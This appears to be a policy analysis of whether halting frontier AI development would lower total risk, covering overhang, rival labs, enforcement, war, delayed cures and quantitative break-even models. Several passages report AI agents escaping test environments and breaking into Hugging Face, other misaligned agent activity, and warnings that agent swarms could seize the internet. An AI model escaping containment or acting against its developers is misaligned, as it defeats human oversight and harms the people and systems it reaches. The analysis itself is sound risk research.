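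Other estimates of the current American lead are similar. In October, Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put it at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot says its Kimi K3 model is comparable to the best American ones. But a joint US-UK government assessment, which Chris McGuire describes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, found K3 closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, report that China appears to be erasing the American lead this year, and quote an expert who calls the gap "narrow and fragile."

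None of these estimates shows how fast Chinese developers would advance without American models to learn from. Gan also uses a figure of one year, but he takes it from the AI Futures Project, so it isn't independent support.

If the estimate is roughly right, an American halt of less than a year would hold back the world's most capable AI almost as well as a global halt. After that, Chinese developers could pass the point where the Americans had stopped, and the halt would reduce the danger less and less. Carlsmith calls the first stage "burning a lead" and the second "dropping out of the race". A single company that halted would have much less time, since its closest rivals may be only a few months behind.

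Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States could slow down without falling behind China because its main advantage is in chips. By Parrack's estimate, the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American lab has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, enough to do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The United States could therefore use part of its computing power to keep up with China's research and the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

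CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that a country's total number of chips matters less than whether it can gather enough of them in one lab. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* makes a similar point about American companies. Google, which probably has the most computing power of them, has only about 15 percent of the world's advanced supply, and OpenAI has 5 to 10 percent. China could narrow the gap with these companies by pooling its chips, even if its national total stayed far behind America's.

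Parrack's argument is about a slowdown, during which research continues. Under a halt, extra chips would not keep American developers ahead, but would help them recover quickly afterwards. The more easily the United States could regain its lead, the larger the overhang it would have when the halt ended. Relying on extra chips to answer the worry about displacement therefore makes the worry about overhang worse.

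It is unclear whether rivals would be less careful. PauseAI notes that people worried about AI risk founded OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and that a pause might let less cautious companies catch up. But the founders' worries have not prevented serious failures. According to Parrack, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity by its agents. These incidents make it harder to assume that the American companies in the lead are always careful, though they don't show that Chinese developers are safer.

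The American lead is also insecure without a halt. Lifland and colleagues think American companies are far from being able to stop a determined government from stealing their models. If they race to build superhuman AI, China might get it soon afterwards. A slower pace would give the companies time to improve security, and could even leave the United States further ahead when superhuman AI arrived. Knowledge also spreads without theft. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, Google published the transformer architecture, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

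Rivals might also slow down if the leader did. Carlsmith illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a country expects a 50 percent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country has reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the chance of extinction, and winning may not be worth that. Each side does best by matching the other, which game theorists call a stag hunt. The example only works if both governments take the danger seriously. Carlsmith notes that a government that didn't might rush whatever the other did.

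### Safety research without new models

Safety researchers learn from the models they study, and some kinds of failure may appear only in models more capable than today's. A halt would leave researchers without new models to study. When development resumed, the first new systems might have weaker safeguards than equally capable systems would have had without the halt.

Researchers also hope that AI will do much of the safety research itself. Carlsmith thinks this matters a great deal because human researchers are "too scarce and slow." Lifland and colleagues would rather slow down late, when AI is approaching superhuman levels, than early, because the dangers will be greater then and smarter AI could make better use of the time. But they also think that starting early could let a government learn how to manage a slowdown while mistakes would do less harm, and that a government that waited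 for the ideal moment might miss it.

Researchers would still have their existing models during a halt, and they have plenty left to learn about them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say the field has "little to no understanding of how these systems function." They think the research needed before development could safely resume might take decades. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt.

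Stopping capability research could also free chips for safety. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a slowdown that would do this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In one illustration, a company cuts the share of its computing power used to make AI more capable from 64 percent to 19 percent and raises the share for other research, including safety, from 4 percent to 11 percent. Most of the rest goes to customers. A halt could free still more computing power, but it would go to safety only if developers chose to use it that way or someone required them to.

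Safety research is hard to separate from research that makes models more capable. PauseAI would let regulators approve some training runs if developers could show the runs were safe, so that researchers could learn from larger models. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to publish the results of their safety work and most of the code. A company that used its safety allowance to improve its models would then share the improvements with its competitors. But companies might respond by keeping their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. Carlsmith thinks proposals that simply shut everything down can fail to make room for the research that the halt is meant to allow time for.

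How much a halt would lose depends on how far safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, and Gan points out that nobody has measured this. A halt would lose little if research on existing models works well, because that research would have more time, or if no safety research works well, because there would be little to learn. The loss is serious only if research on new models would provide much more protection than research on existing ones. Even then, a government would have to weigh the added protection against the danger of building new models to study.

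### Could delay make failure worse?

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. Giving her the chalk makes her fall worse. The philosophers argue that AI safety measures may have the same effect, by postponing the first disaster until AI is powerful enough to do more damage.

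Safety measures would do more harm than good if three assumptions are all true. The first is that AI will certainly cause a serious failure at some point, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails this way, the worse the expected result. The third is that safety measures raise AI's expected power at that first failure.

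A halt need not fit this pattern, because it could delay AI's first failure without making AI more powerful when it fails. Cappelen and colleagues themselves say that their argument could support a ban on some kinds of AI research. The argument depends on how powerful AI is at its first failure, not on the date, so it would count against a halt only if AI ended up more powerful at that point than it would have been without one.

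A halt could bring back the danger if it created an overhang, because developers might then advance so quickly that they passed the capability levels at which a smaller disaster would have warned them. Safety research during the halt could also bring it back if the research prevented small disasters but left developers confident enough to build something far more dangerous.

The assumption that failure is certain can also be questioned. Suppose the first failure would kill 10,000 people without a halt and a million with one. If failure is certain either way, the halt does harm. If the halt also gave developers a chance of avoiding failure altogether, it would reduce expected deaths only if that chance exceeded 99 percent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can become that reliable, because the measures depend on fallible people and equipment, and because preventing every disaster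 takes far more precision than causing one.

But that calculation leaves out everything after the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss an example in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the larger attack on the town the first one, but still saves 2,000 lives. Letting the village be destroyed could make sense only if it prompted people to protect the town and the city. It would have to lower the chance of the attack on the town by about seven percentage points just to make up for the lives lost.

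They reply that a disaster might prompt better protection. The events of 2026 give this limited support. According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, but development went on. Those failures were far smaller than the disasters in the philosophers' argument, and a disaster that killed 10,000 people might provoke a much stronger response. If it didn't, allowing it would have no compensating benefit.

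The argument also assumes that the damage AI could do keeps increasing with its power. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues accept that once a fall is high enough to kill the climber, extra height makes no difference, but they think AI might be able to do worse than kill everyone, for example by torturing people forever. If extinction is the worst possible outcome, postponing a failure that would already have caused it adds no harm and gives everyone more years of life.

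### How the danger depends on the kind of halt

The table compares these dangers for four kinds of halt. Its entries are judgments about their relative size.

| Kind of halt | Overhang | Displacement | Lost safety learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Small, because rivals use new chips and ideas as they arrive | Large within months | Small if rivals share what they learn |
| One country | Moderate, with perhaps a year of progress stored up | Large once foreign developers catch up | Moderate, because foreign developers may not share what they learn |
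| Global and lasting | Grows each year but does no harm while the halt holds | Limited to hidden projects | Potentially large, since no new frontier models appear |
| Global, then collapses | Large after a long halt | Returns when countries start racing again | Potentially large, with little time to make up the loss |

Displacement is the main concern with a one-country halt. Lifland and colleagues think such a halt could gain at most a year or so before a rival caught up, which also limits how much unused progress could build up. They think an international agreement could gain years or even decades. The agreement would leave fewer developers free to continue, but if it collapsed after ten years, every participating country could have a decade of better chips and ideas ready to use.

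Hidden projects would still be a danger under a global halt. PauseAI expects governments to find most of them by tracking chip sales and looking for the buildings and power supplies that large training runs need. That may work well at first but less well later if better algorithms make smaller projects dangerous.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under an international halt and high under continued development with little regulation. They also list the difficulty of implementing a halt as a drawback. Their low rating would be hard to defend if countries were likely to abandon or evade the halt.

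### When everyone is at risk

The distinction between risk offset and risk transfer becomes less useful when the danger is human extinction. Suppose an American halt lowers the chance that an American company causes extinction but raises the chance that a Chinese company does. The danger has moved to a different developer, but the result is a risk offset because the same people would die.

Extinction would kill everyone alive, so a halt could transfer that risk to different people only by delaying it. If a halt moved the danger from 2030 to 2050, some people alive in 2030 would die of other causes before then, and many people alive in 2050 would have been born after 2030. In that limited sense, the halt would transfer risk between generations. But those born after 2030 would never have existed if extinction had come that year, so it is hard to claim that the halt wronged them by passing the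 danger on.

Smaller harms can still move from one group to another. If a US halt led customers elsewhere to adopt a less secure foreign model, hospitals in those countries might suffer more cyberattacks while American hospitals suffered fewer. This would be a risk transfer, since both harms would come from AI but fall on different people, and such transfers raise a question of fairness.

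## Other dangers a halt could create

A halt could prevent a catastrophe from AI and still leave people under a dictatorship, in a war or without a medicine they need. Each of these harms is a risk substitution if it falls on the people the halt protects, and a risk transformation if it falls on others. A halt that prevents extinction protects everyone, so on a strict reading hardly any harms would be transformations. The term is more useful if it covers cases where one group bears most of the new danger while everyone shares the protection.

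In his March 2026 essay, Carlsmith lists ways in which restraining AI could do more harm than good. He worries most that restraint could concentrate power or let authoritarian governments gain ground. He also mentions longer exposure to threats such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, a backlash or political polarization with no gain in safety, overhangs, and wasted effort. Elsewhere, he warns that enforcement could lead to war between great powers. He still thinks people should try hard to make restraint possible.

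### An authoritarian state takes the lead

Amodei gave three reasons in November 2026 for opposing a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. An authoritarian lead would be a countervailing risk, because an authoritarian government that carried on after democracies stopped might use advanced AI to dominate other countries, perhaps permanently.

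In this risk substitution, the AI does what its owners want and the danger comes from the owners, rather than from a careless foreign developer losing control of its AI. The danger would fall on people in every country the state could dominate, and on the state's own citizens, who might be unable to remove their rulers.

Carlsmith describes two ways a halt could make democracies lose their lead. They might regulate AI at home while authoritarian states don't, or an international agreement might give those states time to catch up. An agreement could in principle keep every country in its present position, but he would not be surprised if real agreements made the leading countries lose some or all of their advantage. He thinks people worried about AI safety have often been unwilling to admit this trade-off. He suggests that some may regard permanent dictatorship as far less bad than extinction,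 and that others may doubt that anyone could control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

The evidence consists of argument and guesswork. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the forum writer nonplus (2026), estimates a roughly 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The estimate mixes gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, and it doesn't cover how much a halt would add to that chance. One of the two largest routes to that outcome is an autocracy overtaking the democracies. The other is a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company, which could happen without a halt.

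An AI lead may also be worth less than people assume. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that it may not be technically possible for the United States to use powerful AI to shift the balance of power dramatically in its favor, although some strategists expect this. If the United States couldn't do it, China probably couldn't either.

In his reply to Amodei for the AI Futures Project, Lifland proposes that the United States pause first and then negotiate with China, partly to show China that it is serious. If the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, and look for ways to slow China down.

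Lifland mentions two possible deals. The group's own Plan A is a treaty that would slow the race while safety research continued. The stricter agreement proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) could postpone superintelligence for decades. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the group prefers Plan A to a complete and permanent pause.

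Resuming development works only if American officials realize that the talks have failed while the United States still has a lead. The group itself estimates that China would need about a year to catch up, but the first American-Soviet talks on limiting nuclear missiles took two and a half years.

Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how long it would take to make AI safe. In September, Amodei wrote that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the United States might gain much of the safety it needs without giving up its lead. Lifland expects making AI safe to take many years, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary.

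### Power for whoever enforces the halt

A national regulator can stop an AI project without controlling any AI of its own. Carlsmith compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft without building them and leaves several companies free to compete. There is no such neutral regulator between countries.

An international agreement might let developers resume once they had shown that their next system was safe. An American company would then have to explain its methods to international inspectors. If some inspectors worked for China, the methods could leak, and any secret Chinese project could use them. Governments could avoid such leaks by merging their work into one joint project, or one country could become strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else. Either way, those who decided what AI others could build would also control the most powerful AI.

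A simple halt, with no procedure for approving new systems, would avoid the problem of leaks. But it would still need monitoring, and the monitoring might have to become more intrusive as better algorithms made smaller projects dangerous. Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union was able to run a huge biological weapons program for years because the treaty banning such weapons had no effective means of verification. He thinks that being highly confident nobody was secretly improving algorithms would require surveillance that would be "extremely scary in itself."

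Everyone living under such a system would be exposed to its abuse, so this too replaces one risk with another. No comparable system has existed, so the case for the danger rests on argument.

The main reply is that continued development could also concentrate power. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes how AI could displace human workers and strip most people of economic and political influence, while a tiny number of people controlled the systems. Power might therefore end up with a company or a president if development continues, or with an international agency or the country that dominates it if a halt is enforced. Carlsmith finds it unclear whether some kinds of restraint would increase or reduce this danger overall.

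He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, setting expiry dates for their powers, and requiring them to work in the open. PauseAI also opposes putting AI development in a single organization, because that would create a single point of failure. A shorter halt would reduce the danger too. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could probably prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, mainly by controlling chips, which would require less surveillance than policing research.

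### Conflict over enforcement

A halt with no penalties would restrain only those willing to stop. PauseAI thinks economic sanctions may be enough to enforce an international pause, but says military intervention might be needed in extreme cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, went further in *Pausing AI developments isn’t enough* (2023). He wanted allied nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary to reduce the risk of large training runs.

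A halt could lead to war if a government expelled its inspectors and began rebuilding data centers, or refused to join the agreement at all. Other governments would then have to choose between letting it continue and attacking its computers, by hacking or bombing. Carlsmith thinks the threat of such attacks may be needed to make countries trust an agreement. He also suggests placing approved data centers where other countries could destroy them if the agreement broke down. That would make open cheating less attractive, but a government that feared an attack would also have a reason to hide chips elsewhere.

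If the fighting stayed within one region, the people there would suffer the harm while everyone shared the protection, so this would be a risk transformation. A nuclear war between great powers would be closer to a risk substitution, because its effects would reach most of the world.

Continued development carries some danger of war too. Patell and Guest argue that other countries might become more likely to take extreme preventive action against the United States if they came to see American AI as a severe enough threat. They propose that the United States demonstrate that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival, which it could try to do without halting. A verified halt might also calm these fears.

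Suppose, using invented numbers, that an enforced halt would raise the chance of a major war over ten years from 2 percent to 3 percent. If racing to build AI made the chance without a halt 4 percent instead, the halt would reduce the chance of war, and the analyst should list that as a side benefit. Nobody has data that could show which case is closer to the truth.

### Weaker defenses

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, compares defenders against AI to police officers, who need cars to catch criminals in cars. AI can now find so many flaws in important software that developers have to use AI to find and repair them fast enough. She expects that auditors will likewise need AI to detect AI-assisted fraud, and police will need it to stop armed drones. The software example has the best support because it is already happening.

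How much a halt would weaken these defenses depends on which countries' developers stop. If only American developers stopped, attackers might use newer foreign models against American defenders who have older ones. The defenders could adopt the foreign models too, but a hospital or an army might not trust them. If every country stopped, neither side would gain more capable models, and defenders could keep using today's models to repair software.

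Even during a halt, abilities that only the best models have today could spread to more people, through cheaper copies or better ways of using old models. Carlsmith thinks the risk of a biological catastrophe could rise significantly as AI gives more people such abilities, and that defenses may not keep up. He sees this as one argument that any pause should come early, before there are models that can help make biological weapons.

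Waiting longer for better AI also means longer exposure to dangers that have little to do with AI. Carlsmith uses a figure of 0.1 percent a year for the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. That is about 10 percent over a century, rounded up from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6 percent. At that rate, the chance of such a catastrophe during a five-year halt would be about half a percent. But further AI development might have removed only a small part of that risk in those years, and Carlsmith thinks the first years after safe superintelligence is invented could still be quite dangerous.

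Almost everyone benefits from protection against pandemics and cyberattacks, so a halt that weakened it would mainly replace one risk with another for the same people, though places with weak health systems or badly maintained computers would suffer most. The best reply is that a halt could hold back attackers too. People could also use the time to improve defenses that don't depend on new models. But a halt that bound only the more careful countries would be hard to defend on these grounds.

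### Deaths from delayed cures

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. If he is right about AI and a halt delayed the cures, people would die who would otherwise have lived.

A halt that delayed new cures could lead to a very large number of deaths. About 60 million people die each year, by Carlsmith's figures, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. If AI led to cures that prevented a third of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 20 million more deaths, and each month about 1.7 million. Nick Bostrom starts from losses of this kind when he calculates how long people should be willing to wait for superintelligence.

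We have measurements of the death rate but not of how a halt would affect cures. A one-year halt might delay a cure by less than a year, because scientists could keep using existing models and clinical trials would take time even with better AI. The delay could also be longer than the halt if companies laid off their researchers and had to rebuild their teams. Amodei's forecast of five to ten years is an informed opinion, but his company stands to gain if people believe it.

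Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that rushing would kill everyone, patients included, while taking the time to do the job properly would preserve the benefits for later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, similarly told the news site Semafor in July 2026 that people who want the growth and abundance have to avoid the risks first. This is a good answer for humanity as a whole, but for a patient who dies in the third year of a halt, a delayed cure is no different from a lost one, unless AI would have killed the patient sooner.

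Delayed cures would mostly endanger older and sicker people. Many of them would have died of other causes before an AI catastrophe, so they also gain the least from preventing one. The young and later generations would receive most of the protection. This makes delayed cures a risk transformation, and the closest match to the workers who die cleaning up toxic waste to protect their neighbors.

A narrower halt might save many of these patients. PauseAI wants to restrict only the largest general models and exempt narrow ones, such as those for medical diagnosis. Carlsmith agrees that narrow systems could deliver some of the benefits, but he suspects giving up general ones would sacrifice more of them than supporters hope.

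### Failure to resume, and backlash

A halt could also last forever. PauseAI cites Bostrom's worry that AI might become taboo, so that people never gained its benefits or its help against other existential risks. PauseAI proposes stating in advance that development should resume once developers can build provably safe AI, but that condition could itself make the halt indefinite. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* doubts that anyone could meet a strict standard of proof within decades, or perhaps even centuries. Later generations would bear most of the resulting stagnation. Carlsmith, however, doubts that countries could sustain a halt for decades even if they wanted to.

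A badly designed halt might also discredit the next one. If a government shut down useful work without making anyone safer, voters and companies might turn against AI regulation altogether, or one political party might make opposing it a cause. A later government could then be unable to stop AI when the danger was clearer. This would be a risk offset. PauseAI accepts that a political compromise, such as a poorly enforced international pause, could be worse than no pause at all.

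### Co-benefits

A halt would also postpone accidents too small to count as catastrophes. In September, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A halt on more capable models would make that less likely, if today's models couldn't do it.

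A halt would also delay criminals' access to more capable tools for fraud and cyberattacks. This benefit includes only lesser misuse, because an AI-assisted attack that killed tens of millions of people would be part of the target risk. If only one company stopped, the benefit would be small, since criminals could use its rivals' models.

Work would probably change more slowly. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project expects a slower pace to soften mass job losses and give governments more time to make policy. But a slower pace may not protect jobs for long. In the group's scenario for a slowdown, only 8 percent of Americans still do paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A full halt would protect jobs more while it lasted, although companies could still replace workers with existing models.

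If people lose their work, they could also lose political influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people largely because they needed people to take part. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted, and companies that profited from AI could use their wealth to influence policy. Small improvements in AI capability could be enough to cause this, without any AI seizing power, and the loss of influence might become irreversible.

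A halt would slow this process without stopping it, because existing models would continue to spread through the economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives, as do critics who warn that a halt could give authoritarian states the lead. It would be inconsistent to accept one argument as a reason to worry and dismiss the other as speculation.

### The full list

The table lists these dangers and benefits together with the risk offsets and transfers that could bring back an AI catastrophe. "Measured" means someone has observed the effect or an important part of it, "modeled" means someone has calculated it from assumptions, and "argued" means the case rests on reasoning or personal judgment. The types and the reversibility entries are also judgments.

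| Entry | Type | Who is affected | Kind of halt | Reversible? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhang | Offset | Everyone | Any that ends, above all a long global halt that collapses | Yes until developers use it | Chip progress measured; effect on pace modeled; harm argued |
| Less careful developers take over | Offset; transfer for smaller harms | Everyone, or users of the less safe models | One company or one country | Partly, if the former leader catches up | Time to catch up modeled; carelessness argued |
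| Lost safety learning | Offset | Everyone | Any, above all global | Yes, if research catches up before new models spread | Argued |
| More powerful AI at its first serious failure | Offset | Everyone | Any followed by rapid progress | No | Argued |
| Backlash against later safety measures | Offset | Everyone | Any that is badly designed | Yes, given time | Argued |
| Authoritarian lead | Substitution | Citizens of that state and of countries it dominates | One country, or global with cheating | Perhaps not | Argued |
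| Power for the enforcer | Substitution | Everyone under the system | Global | Uncertain | Argued |
| War over enforcement | Transformation; substitution if it spreads worldwide | People in the countries at war, or most of the world | Global, with cheats or holdouts | No | Argued |
| Weaker defenses | Substitution | Everyone, above all people in poorly protected places | Above all one country | Defenses yes, deaths no | Use of AI to repair software observed; effect of a halt argued |
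| Delayed cures | Transformation | People who are ill during the halt | Any that slows medical research | No for those who die | Death rate measured; delay argued |
| Failure to resume | Transformation | Later generations | Global and lasting | In principle | Argued |
| Fewer accidents and less misuse | Co-benefit | Potential victims | Above all global | Ends with the halt | Some incidents observed; effect of a halt argued |
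| Slower disruption of work and loss of influence | Co-benefit | Workers and citizens | Above all global | Ends with the halt | Argued |

The table makes two mistakes easier to spot. One is counting a single loss twice, as a forgone benefit and as a countervailing risk. Suppose an economist values the cures that a halt would delay at $2 trillion a year. Much of that sum is what people would pay to live longer, so adding the patients' deaths as a separate item would count the same patients twice. For the same reason, the table has no separate row for longer exposure to pandemics and other threats. To the extent that better AI would have reduced those threats, the row on weaker defenses already includes the loss.

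The other mistake is to add up dangers that can't occur together. An overhang does its harm when a halt ends, and permanent stagnation requires that the halt never end. If an analyst scores each at 10 points of harm and thinks one or the other will happen, the expected harm is 10 points, not 20, whatever the odds of each.

The risk that AI escapes all human control and the risk that AI keeps a dictator in power also can't simply be added together. nonplus's estimate of a 23 percent chance that a tiny group controls the future assumes that superintelligence obeys its owners. Someone who sees a 40 percent chance that it won't can apply the 23 percent only to the remaining 60 percent, which gives about 14 percent. The chance of one disaster or the other is then about 54 percent, rather than the 63 percent that comes from adding 40 and 23.

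## Comparing the two sides when numbers can be given

An analyst who has put a number on each of these dangers, counting none twice, can use a short inequality to check whether a halt would lower the total risk.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the target risk, the probability of catastrophe if development continues at its present pace. A halt removes a share r of that risk. Overhang, less careful rivals and other offsets bring back a share b of it. The halt also adds q, the extra risk from other dangers such as war or dictatorship, with each danger weighted by how bad it would be compared with the catastrophe. The halt lowers total risk if

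p(r − b) > q

If r is greater than b, this holds whenever p is above q/(r − b), which is the break-even probability.

In an invented example, a halt removes half of the target risk (r = 0.5), offsets bring back a fifth of the original risk (b = 0.2), and other dangers add the equivalent of three percentage points (q = 0.03). The break-even probability is 0.03/(0.5 − 0.2), or 10 percent. If p is 20 percent, the halt removes 10 points of risk, offsets bring back 4, and other dangers add 3, so net risk falls by 3 points. If p is 5 percent, the halt removes 2.5 points, offsets bring back 1, and other dangers add 3, so net risk rises by 1.5 points.

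The weights in q are moral judgments, so people who agree on every forecast can still get different values of q. Suppose the halt raises the chance of a lasting dictatorship by 5 points and the chance of a major war by 5 points. For someone who thinks the dictatorship is half as bad as the catastrophe and the war a tenth as bad, q is 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 points. If that person instead thought the dictatorship was just as bad as the catastrophe, q would be 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 points, and the break-even probability would be 18 percent.

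Co-benefits, such as fewer small accidents, reduce q. If they outweigh the other dangers, q is negative. A halt then lowers total risk at every value of p, as long as it removes more of the target risk than it adds back.

The table varies the invented example.

| Case | r | b | q | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 10 percent |
| Other dangers twice as large | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 20 percent |
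| Offsets twice as large | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 30 percent |
| Offsets nearly cancel the benefit | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.03 | None (the formula gives 150 percent) |
| Offsets cancel the benefit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | None |

If b is at least as large as r and q is positive, the halt raises total risk whatever the chance of catastrophe, p. It also raises total risk at every p if the benefit is so small that q is larger than r − b, as in the fourth row.

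Some disputes about a halt therefore don't depend on how dangerous AI is. Even a person who puts p at 80 percent should oppose a halt by one company if rivals would bring back all the danger it removed. With p at only 5 percent, a person could still support a verified international halt that removed 80 percent of the risk, brought back 10 percent and added 2 percentage points of new risk, because the break-even probability would be about 3 percent.

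The inequality does not account for time. How much risk a halt removes depends on when it starts, how long it lasts and what researchers learn in the meantime, so estimating the reduction requires a model of how the danger builds up.

### Danger per month and danger per advance

State hazard is danger that grows with each month people spend with AI of a given capability. For example, a deployed model may act against its developers' intentions, and it has more chances to do so the longer it runs. Step hazard is danger that comes with each advance in capability, however long the advance takes, because nobody yet knows how the stronger model will behave. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014).

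A halt stops step hazard for as long as it lasts, while state hazard continues. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that each month with today's models carries a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe and that the advance to the next generation carries a 5 percent chance. Waiting a year before the advance adds about 2.4 percentage points. If researchers learn nothing in that year, the total risk rises to about 7 percent. If they make the advance half as dangerous, the total is just under 5 percent, almost the same as without the wait.

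A permanent halt would avoid the advance, but if nobody made existing models safer, their monthly danger would add up to more than the 5 percent after a little over two years. This comparison leaves out the monthly danger of living with the next generation, which a permanent halt would also avoid. A slowdown is worse than a halt in one respect, because developers still make every advance and people spend longer at each level.

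### Gan's model: a ceiling on danger and a limit on delay

The economist Gan models both hazards together and asks whether a government could limit both the danger and the delay. The model covers the period from AI that can do all of a developer's software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly every mental task. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI.

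In the model, a developer at full speed uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Stronger models also speed up the research that produces their successors, and the two effects make research 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. The developer therefore covers the second half of the distance in the last three months, which is also when three-quarters of the danger arises.

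Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. The hazard rate, which is roughly the chance of catastrophe per month, is

(state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−S)

Each addition to S therefore cuts all later danger by the same proportion. A month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of that danger. Moving all computing power into safety research makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, because each extra chip helps less than the one before.

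The government promises that the chance of catastrophe, for three companies together, will never exceed about 4.8 percent in any month. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival might overtake the developer after that. The monthly ceiling gives little protection by itself. If the risk stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months that the limit on delay allows, the total chance of catastrophe would reach 77 percent.

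Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Even if all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so they would need at least 17.2 of the 30 months. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, they would need more than 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

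Gan proposes that a developer first halt capability research for a year and put all its computing power into safety research. The developer then follows its original path a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, it can keep to the original pace with 12.5 percent of its chips instead of 50 percent and use the rest for safety research.

Under this policy, both promises hold as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that limit, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed baseline. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the chance falls to 2 percent. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. If a government could be sure that productivity would be no lower than assumed, it could choose a shorter halt of seven and a half months. Customers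 would then lose about 4 percent of the five-year value, and the chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent.

A halt can help even if nobody learns anything from it. Gan considers a 12-month pause in a world where safety research produces no knowledge. Computing power still grows during the pause, so the developer afterward moves faster through the later, more dangerous levels and spends less time at each. If the pause starts immediately, while models are still fairly safe, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. If it starts later, people have to live with a more dangerous model while they wait. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, and one that starts in month 15 raises it by 7.7 percentage points.

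Other writers fear this fast catch-up, which they call overhang, but it lowers risk in the model because the danger of an advance there depends only on its size. Gan acknowledges that even an early pause could raise the risk if hurried advances were more dangerous than slow ones. A slowdown has no catch-up to reduce the risk. In one example, a permanent cap on capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points when safety research produces nothing.

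The main inputs are all judgments rather than measurements. The 75 percent, the 18 months and the year before a rival catches up come directly from the AI Futures Project. The productivity of safety research comes indirectly from the group's judgment that strict safety rules would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats those rules as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to have that effect. The model therefore can't serve as evidence that a year's pause would make AI much safer, because its inputs already assume that it would.

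The model does show how much depends on the productivity of safety research. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, with the full-speed risk still at 75 percent, a developer that slowed down just enough to stay under the ceiling would use 52 months of delay. Although each month would be safer, there would be so many more of them that the chance of catastrophe would rise to 95 percent.

The 75 percent figure matters much more for whether the policy is worth having than for whether it is possible. Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, lowering the ceiling to match, and the policy needed the same productivity each time. But a lower full-speed risk leaves less to gain. Cutting the risk from 75 to 8 percent lowers it by 67 percentage points, so other dangers would have to be enormous to outweigh the benefit. If the full-speed risk is 5 percent, no policy can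 lower it by more than 5 points, and a modest rise in the chance of war or dictatorship could cancel the gain.

### Bostrom's models: how long should people wait?

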